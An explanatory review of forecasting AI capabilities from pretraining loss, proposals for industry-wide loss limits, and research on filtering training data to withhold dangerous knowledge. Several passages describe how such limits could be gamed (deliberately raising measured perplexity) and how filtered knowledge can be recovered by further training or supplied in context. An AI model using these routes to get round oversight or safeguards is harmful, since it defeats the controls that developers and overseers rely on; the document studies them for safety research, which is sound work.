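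The loss depends on K/C, where C is the training compute and K is a constant that depends on the recipe. A new recipe that halves K therefore lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the compute. Developers choose C, and K stays the same if they keep the recipe, so they can use small runs to forecast the loss of a bigger model. To forecast models two years away, they also need to estimate K for future recipes, which depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

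### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast for a commercial model is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's researchers predicted its final loss on company code they had kept out of the training data. They fitted a power law with a constant floor to the losses of smaller models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

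OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The negative logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power of compute, as in the direct law that Krajewski and colleagues later tested. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems, which small models almost never solve, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one they chose to show. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

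The earlier trend reversed on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even when the outcome went against them. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 got essentially every question right. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a worse score. The report also contains no advance forecasts for the bar exam and the other exams that made the model famous, or for image understanding.

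OpenAI could forecast loss over a 10,000-fold range of compute, as well as one carefully chosen benchmark score. Both forecasts kept the training recipe fixed, and neither helped predict GPT-5.

### A record of thirteen base models

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). It reports the loss on held-out company code of 13 base models, which go back to GPT-3.5 and span many training recipes. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives several of the figures, and the perplexities below are calculated from them.

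| Base model | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |

Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, excluding an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

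The slow line averages over an uneven period. At 0.022 nats a year, the total gain over more than three years is less than 0.09 nats, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 from April 2026. By that reading, pretraining at OpenAI improved little for a long time and then improved quickly.

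Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows how long the loss would take to fall from 0.76 to that range at three different rates.

| Rate | Fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Average from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 | about 0.06 | 1 year | 1.3 years |
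| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |

### Why a fixed recipe would have slowed down

Under a fixed recipe, steady growth in compute improves the model less each year. Suppose compute grows fourfold every year, the scaling exponent β is 0.2, and the loss starts 0.40 nats above its floor. Each year removes 24% of the remaining loss above the floor, so the loss falls by 0.10 nats in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.06 in the third. Plotted against time, the curve should flatten, but OpenAI's curve got steeper.

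More compute could explain the faster fall in loss only if compute had begun growing much faster than before. For loss to fall seven times as fast from the same starting point, the logarithm of C/K has to grow seven times as fast. If C/K used to double every year, it would now have to grow 128-fold every year. Hardware purchases on that scale are implausible, so either the training recipe improved a great deal or the chart partly reflects something else.

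The most ordinary explanation for the break in the trend is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used spare compute for a few larger runs in quick succession. The dates fit this account reasonably well. Spud arrived around the time of the break, and GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which leaves enough time for a large training run. Outsiders usually estimate that such a run takes three to four months.

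If the fast pace comes from a backlog, loss should soon start falling more slowly as the backlog runs out. If AI systems are now speeding up pretraining research itself, the fast pace could continue or even increase. Pachocki leans towards more improvement. He wrote that a similar avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). There is less than a year of data after the break, and it fits both explanations.

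Some of the break could also come from the way OpenAI measured loss:

- **More code in training.** The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that recent models train with more focus on code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Given how strongly mixture weights affect loss in the experiments on data mixtures, this is a serious objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and miscellaneous data and found that the three correlated strongly. That is some reassurance, but OpenAI's models may have shifted towards code more than those did.
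- **A new tokeniser.** GPT-4o's tokeniser differs from GPT-4's, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A later change could matter more. A tokeniser that cut the same code into 18% more tokens would lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 without any improvement in the model. There is no sign that OpenAI made such a change in 2026.
- **A small test set.** OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Random error in a small set is partly the same for every model, though, so it is more likely to distort the absolute numbers than to create a sudden change in slope.

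OpenAI could settle much of this by releasing more data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. With compute figures, readers could estimate how much of the fall came from C and how much from K. The same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose would test Ord's objection directly.

### Capability indices without a matching break

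On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's standard models rose from 153.3 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, a rate of about 13 or 14 points a year. That continues the frontier's trend since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. If loss drove ability in the same way throughout, the rise in benchmark scores should also have sped up sharply in 2026.

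A forecast based on loss does just as poorly for the earlier period. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, 27 points below GPT-5.2, even though the two had similar pretraining losses. As with GPT-4o and o3, most of the gain must have come after pretraining.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested trend forecasts more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to early data, checked it against later models, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead. On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as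 fast.

Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and laboratories have not trained models much for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

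Two straight lines fit past scores well, but a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had only the first. The best model in June 2024 scored 130 on Epoch AI's index, and non-reasoning models were improving by about 6 points a year. Extending that line gives 142 for June 2026, but the actual figure was 162.5. The forecast would have failed because the way models were built changed, and the earlier scores gave no indication of when that would happen.

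The date when a trend appears to speed up can depend on which company has the leading models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry-wide trend followed OpenAI and then Anthropic, but because each company sped up only once, it never reached four times its original slope. If the second speed-up was only Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, it is weak evidence that AI research as a whole is accelerating again. The data for each company are sparse and noisy, but the argument is a good warning against inferring a cause from a combined trend.

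METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a different reason on December 5, 2026, for why loss broke from its trend while the indices did not. They suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Their comparison covered Epoch AI's index and METR's own, MCI, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had used two weeks earlier in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

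Such a difference could hide an improvement in the base model. A score on either index reflects both the base model and what the finished model gains from long reasoning. If a newer model starts from a much better base but gains less from each extra token of reasoning, its score could stay on the old trend line. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its usual reports. The hypothesis also requires the two effects to offset each other fairly closely. A direct test would compare models from before and after February 2026 at several fixed output lengths, including very short ones. If the hypothesis is right, the break from the old trend should be clearest in the short answers.

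### Loss as the basis for common limits

Pachocki published the record partly to argue that developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. In his view, the methods for training finished models mostly draw on intelligence that comes from learning to compress, or equivalently predict, a very large body of data. He thinks new and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression, so developers should be able to use a measure of compression to anticipate them even when nobody has written a test for them. He also argues that loss has stayed informative while benchmarks have become outdated within months of release, and that it would work no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves.

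He proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. One example is a successor to today's monitors of chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before answering. He also wants developers to have agreed, by the time anyone first uses the next models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack the safety arguments made for them.

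Pachocki says he does not know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. His proposal does not require that knowledge, because a limit only needs to stop developers before they reach unfamiliar levels. But his uncertainty makes the choice of number partly arbitrary. Developers could use a good forecast of loss to predict when they will reach 0.70, but not whether 0.70 is dangerous.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws for text, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but he doubts that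 loss alone can serve as a limit.

One of his objections, as The Rupture Brief reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), is that the numbers aren't comparable, since each company measures loss on its own codebase. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) raises a related problem with tokenisers. Anthropic's tokeniser splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token.

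Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one company's tokeniser cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 300, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, and only the second model is below a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score, and several OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment is easy. It is easy if everyone tests on the same text, but sharing a test set is harder, because each company has to keep the text out of its training data and outsiders have to be able to check that it did.

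Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". His figures show how much room there is for capability to improve this way. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, has almost the same loss as GPT-4o, about 0.904, but a capability score of 142.5, compared with GPT-4o's 127. In the same reply, he raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

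Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if loss stopped falling. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, adjusting for differences between tokenisers. The reasoning models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He then used that loss and the release date to predict each finished model's score on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (52%, 95% interval 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower pretraining loss.

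If that carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and there are reasons to expect a smaller slowdown. The models he studied come from a period without a limit, when developers could still gain from better pretraining. Under a limit, they would move researchers and compute to other work. OpenAI's history also suggests a smaller slowdown, since its models gained 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost 10 points a year, with little change in loss.

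A developer could also deliberately keep a model's measured loss high. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can otherwise be highly capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could do this deliberately on a known dataset, but thinks loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures.

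Stein-Perlman also objects that better methods would keep accumulating under a limit on finished models, and he would rather cap compute. In the formula, K would keep falling while the limit held, so whoever eventually broke it could go far past it very quickly. A cap on compute has its own weakness, because loss can still fall as K does. The 2026 record gives some support to this concern if, as seems likely, much of the recent fall came from better recipes.

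Loss seems most useful for comparing one company's successive models on the same held-out text. If it were the only limit used across companies, it would miss most of what happened at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025.

### The best score a given budget can buy

Forecasts can also skip loss and estimate from pretraining compute how good a finished model could be. *Prescriptive Scaling*, from February 2026, does this with thousands of public open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues estimate a "capability boundary", the score that only 2% of models with a given compute budget exceed. The boundary has the same S shape as the curves that convert loss into scores, but with the logarithm of pretraining compute in place of loss.

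The fit penalises a boundary that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high, so the curve lies near the top of the models' scores. Using the top 2% rather than the single best score keeps a few outliers from determining the curve.

The table gives the estimated boundary at 10²⁴ FLOPs, slightly less than twice Chinchilla's compute, and shows how later models compared with older boundaries.

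| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Some exceeded the early boundary |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Boundary kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
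| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% | Stable |

Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a boundary in one period and tested it in the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a good result, but a two-point error means that up to 4% of new models beat the boundary instead of the intended 2%, and the error doesn't measure how far they beat it. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

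The test was also fairly easy. Each later period lasted only three months, and the researchers compared boundaries only over amounts of compute that both periods covered. Success therefore shows that a boundary stayed in place for a few months, but not whether it could predict the performance of a model much larger than any before it.

The compute-based boundary was least reliable in competition mathematics, where developers were improving their training methods fastest and the boundary moved upwards at the same compute. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this shift with more than 2,000 further models released up to March 2026, including new families such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. They found no clear evidence of contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, in leading models' scores on a 2025 mathematics contest. Better training after pretraining is a likelier cause, and it fits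 the acceleration that Epoch AI found in mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a base model with more compute often scored lower than one with less, while the boundary for finished models rose much more consistently with compute. Compute seems to predict what developers can eventually get out of a base model better than it predicts how that model performs before further training. They present the boundary as a summary of current practice that needs refitting when practice changes, and a sudden rise in the share of models above it is the sign that it needs refitting.

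### No matching record for images or sound

All of this industry evidence concerns text or code. GPT-4 could accept images, but OpenAI's forecasts covered only code. The 2026 loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic are also for code, and the six benchmarks in *Prescriptive Scaling* are all text. Neither company's record includes losses on captions, image codes or speech for successive generations of models.

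We therefore do not know whether multimodal loss also began to fall faster in 2026. The code record is consistent with two explanations. A better optimiser or network design would probably have helped with images and sound as well as code. A larger share of code in the training data could have made models worse at images and sound, since Khandelwal and colleagues found that data types compete for a model's capacity.

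A multimodal record would also be harder to keep, because losses on image codes stop being comparable when a developer changes its image tokeniser. A better measure would be the loss per character on the captions of a fixed set of unpublished pictures. The developer would also have to keep the image resolution fixed, or report it. For sound, the equivalent would be the loss on transcripts of a fixed set of unpublished recordings. Neither would measure how well a model generates pictures or speech. Forecasts of that have so far come from scaling laws fitted within a single training recipe.

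## Whether choosing training data can control capabilities

A common limit on pretraining loss would hold back everything a model learns, whereas data filtering is meant to keep the model ignorant of one subject while it learns the rest normally. In experiments since 2025, filtering has worked well for large bodies of specialist knowledge, such as medicine or a branch of biology, but much less well for general behaviour, such as producing toxic text. Nearly all the evidence comes from text models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

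The argument for filtering training data is that knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model. Developers usually train a model to decline dangerous requests, which changes its answers but leaves the knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews evidence that models get most of their core knowledge from pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards. If a subject was missing from pretraining, later users can draw out little knowledge of it. That matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor or recall the copies.

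### Removing whole documents

In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their target was the material covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself. They filtered the training data in four steps:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the target subject.
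2. A program searched every training document for those terms. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 91% of the total, without further checks.
3. A small classifier gave each remaining document a probability of belonging to the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, which covered the target, ordinary biology and general text.
4. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and kept the others.

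Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, all with the same architecture and each on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were a mid-training phase. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in mid-training. In a milder version, they used the classifier on the mid-training data and removed only 5.0% of it. The classifier kept nearly half of the documents the keywords had caught there, so filtering by keywords alone removes a lot of harmless text.

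It is hard to measure whether a model lacks knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. They therefore made two harder versions. The first has the 868 questions that remained after they dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. The second has 1,076 questions, for which they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

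The filtered models did no better than chance when the options were hidden. When the options were visible, they still did worse than the unfiltered model, but their scores did not fall as close to chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining score came from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of other academic subjects, everyday reasoning or reading comprehension.

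The effect also lasted when the filtered models were trained further. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text left their scores on the target subject unchanged, and they resisted learning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The standard used for added domain data counts an ability as new only if light tuning could not have brought it out. By that standard, the knowledge was absent rather than hidden. But the original training used about 1,800 times as many tokens, and Casper and colleagues expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard of this kind.

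### Removing only the relevant tokens

Deleting whole documents from the training data removes harmless text along with the target, and the documents a developer keeps may still contain short passages that teach the model something unwanted. In an early example, OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from the few words of French quoted in some of its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in because models small enough for their experiments have no dangerous abilities to measure. Their method also had four steps:

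1. They labelled sample text with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical features. Neighbouring tokens counted too if they activated at least one such feature.
2. They trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.
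3. They ran the classifier over all the training data and marked the medical tokens.
4. They trained new models on the marked data in one of two ways. With loss masking, a model receives the medical tokens as context, but training ignores how well it predicts them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never receives them at all.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on data filtered with varying strictness, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same increase in loss on medical text, token filtering consistently raised the loss on biology text less than document filtering did.

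Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, in a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford express the effect as the share of compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The last column converts that share into a model size, assuming tokens grow in proportion to parameters.

| Filter used for the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Compute for an unfiltered model with the same medical loss | Approximate size of that unfiltered model |
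|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1/30 | 330 million parameters |
| Token removal | 1/7,000 | 20 million parameters |

Token removal has a clear advantage, but the figure of 7,000 is less certain. Under the same assumption, the largest model in the study used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the comparison probably relies on extending the unfiltered curve to models smaller than any in the series.

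Measuring only loss could also exaggerate the benefit of loss masking, because masking directly stops a model from learning to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore tuned their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects. On common health questions from users, token filtering made correct answers ten to twenty times rarer, and one model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

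Removing medical tokens from the training data made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, despite the risk that the model would not recognise them. After training on examples of refusals, the token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it rarely declined ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents declined both kinds almost equally often. Rathi and Radford think that a model can easily learn to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different parts of medicine.

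### What the remaining data can still teach

A model may still learn an ability from related material after all direct examples of it are deleted. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with CLIP, a contrastive model. They removed whole visual styles from the training data and kept the model and the training process the same. The table shows how often the resulting models correctly named the objects in a set of sketches.

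| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles of drawing, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects on the list of possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects that are not on the list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Adding paintings, clip art and other drawings to the training data restored about 43% of the accuracy lost by training on photographs alone. Also adding sketches of unrelated objects raised that to 70%. A developer who deleted only the sketches of the target objects could therefore leave much of the ability in place.

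The third row is odd because adding sketches slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating any sketch as one of the objects it had seen in training sketches. The fourth row supports this explanation, since accuracy rose when the training sketches showed objects that could not be answers. A filter's effect can therefore depend on which wrong answers the remaining data makes more likely, as well as on how much useful data is left.

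Related data did not always help. The models failed on very simple doodles even after training on every other style, apparently because the doodles shared too few visual features with those styles.

A model's ability to recognise combinations of familiar things is especially hard to remove by filtering its training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP's performance on a new pair of objects can be accurately predicted from how often each object appears separately in the training data. A developer could delete every picture that shows two particular objects together, and the model could still recognise the pair if both were common in other pictures.

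Language models can also infer general knowledge from evidence scattered through their training data. Casper and colleagues cite several demonstrations of this, but consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities could arise this way from realistically filtered data. The modest transfer between pictures and text puzzles raises the same question for multimodal models, since a filter that checks only text would miss a diagram containing the same information.

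### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model can use information it never learned in training if that information is included with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but left the general ability to read and reason about biology.

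The objection is strong for models that can search the web, but it has two weaknesses. If the answer is easy to find, the model adds less, because a person could look it up without the model. For harder problems, experts tend to search better than beginners, and a model without specialist knowledge may search as poorly as a beginner. Casper and colleagues think this is plausible but know of no direct test in large models.

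Companies that keep their models on their own servers can also take advantage of this limitation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without certain dual-use knowledge, then connect it to a restricted database for trusted users. That would preserve some legitimate uses that the missing knowledge would otherwise prevent.

### Imperfect labels and shared knowledge

Filtering depends on a classifier that can find the targeted material in a very large collection of text. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing more borderline material, but this raised the loss on other subjects.

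Rathi and Radford used labelling tools that were much more capable than the models they trained, an advantage that a company building the world's most capable model would not have. The effect of filtering grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that it could shrink in much larger models, which may learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering.

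Some knowledge has both good and bad uses, and better labels will not settle what to do with it. Virology papers can help with vaccine research as well as dangerous experiments, and computer security defenders have to understand the attacks they are trying to stop. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely connected to useful ones. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by using an existing test as their target, but a company would have to decide for itself which knowledge to filter out.

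*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as costly, prone to error and slow to give feedback. A developer may learn only at the end of a long training run that a data filter missed something, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) concludes that filtering training data seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when it covers broad domains of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. The report assesses the method favourably overall, but adds that researchers do not fully understand how training data produces abilities.

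O'Brien and colleagues offer a likely reason for the difference. A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. But a tendency such as rudeness needs no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from ordinary text. The team re-examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful material, and found no consistent gain in durability. Some filtered models were easier to provoke into harmful answers, perhaps because they had seen too few examples to recognise what they should avoid.

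Filtering can also fail to remove knowledge if it targets too narrow a topic. Casper and colleagues report that removing material on whole scientific or engineering fields has generally produced lasting gaps in what models know, while removing niche topics has not. They also mention that a version of filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders can't tell whether the method failed in that case or the filter was too weak.

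Sources differ on what choosing training data can control. The *Singapore Consensus* (August 2026) says that work on pretraining data provides strong safeguards against harmful tendencies as well as harmful abilities. That work includes choosing and adding data, which may shape behaviour better than deleting it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models but recommends using it alongside others.

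Commercial practice seems less ambitious than the experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), also from November, describes removing duplicates, sensitive personal data and sexual content from the pretraining data. It leaves filters for individual harms to future versions.

### Evidence from images and sound

*Deep Ignorance* and the token-level study both used text-only models, and O'Brien and colleagues list multimodal models as future work. The CLIP experiments used images, but CLIP models match images to captions and cannot hold a conversation or write an explanation.

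*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test in a generative vision-language model. The researchers took a vision network and a language model that had both learned a certain concept, then left that concept out of the paired images and text used to connect them. The combined model failed to recognise the concept in pictures.

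They explain this by comparing how the two kinds of network organise concepts. If both organised them in the same way, a simple connecting layer could learn the correspondence from some concepts and extend it to the rest. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in one network, the same sum would have to hold in the other. Gideoni and colleagues tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". All the text models they tried ranked the right concept among their top ten answers more than 75% of the time, while all the vision models did so less than 45% of the time. The connecting layer therefore can't rely on a shared structure and has to learn some concepts from paired examples.

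This result shows that the choice of paired data can control what a vision-language model recognises, as Ma and Narayanan's digit experiments also suggested. But both parts of the model kept their knowledge of the missing concept. The filter only prevented the model from connecting the knowledge in the two parts, so the gap is much shallower than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and would probably be less durable.

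For audio, no one seems to have published a test that removes a subject from a model's training data and then measures how much ability the model loses. Such a test would have to filter recordings and their transcripts together, because removing the transcripts alone might leave the same information in the speech.

### A prediction from exchange rates

The exchange rates that Liew and colleagues measured suggest a way to predict when filtering will work. The less easily other data can replace the removed material, the more likely the model should be to lose the ability. This is an inference from their results that nobody has tested directly.

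If a dataset contains 1 trillion tokens of text and 100 billion tokens of captions, the text helps a model predict captions only as much as 13 billion more caption tokens would, so deleting the captions removes 88% of the effective data for that task. If the 100 billion tokens instead come from documents that mix text and images, the plain text helps the model predict such documents as much as another 1.34 trillion tokens of them would, so deleting the mixed documents removes only 7%.

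The second deletion would still have some effect, because a model also has to adapt to the format of documents with images. In Liew and colleagues' law, this adaptation can lower the loss on such documents by up to 0.42 nats, and a blend with only 10% of its tokens from these documents eventually produces about 80% of that reduction. For captions, the same share produces only 18% of the possible shift. A leaky filter should therefore do much worse where other data is a good substitute.

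The same idea can describe how much useful knowledge a filter destroys. Captions also help a model predict plain text, so deleting them removes some of its general language skill. The best target for a filter is a subject that a model can learn only from material about that subject, and whose material helps it learn little else. Medicine came fairly close in Rathi and Radford's experiments, since their models failed the medical exams but kept most of their knowledge of biology. Sketches are an intermediate case. A niche topic within a large field is a poor target if a model can learn much of the same material from the rest of the field, and toxic behaviour is a worse one if a model can learn it from nearly any text.

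The prediction could fail because exchange rates describe average loss, while an ability may depend on a few rare facts. The pretrained vision encoder that Liew and colleagues used had also learned from many images, so deleting captions from later training would not remove everything the system had learned about images.

To test this directly, researchers could measure exchange rates for perhaps ten kinds of data, including captions, mixed documents, speech and several scientific subjects. For each kind, they would then train a model without it, replacing the deleted tokens with general data and keeping the architecture and total training the same. The starting networks, including any vision encoder, would also need to have been trained without the deleted data. After giving every model the same small amount of tuning, the researchers would measure its ability in the missing area and in all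 others. If the inference is right, removing the kinds of data with the lowest exchange rates should leave the largest lasting gaps at several model sizes. An ability that survived the deletion of its data despite a very low exchange rate would be strong evidence against the inference.
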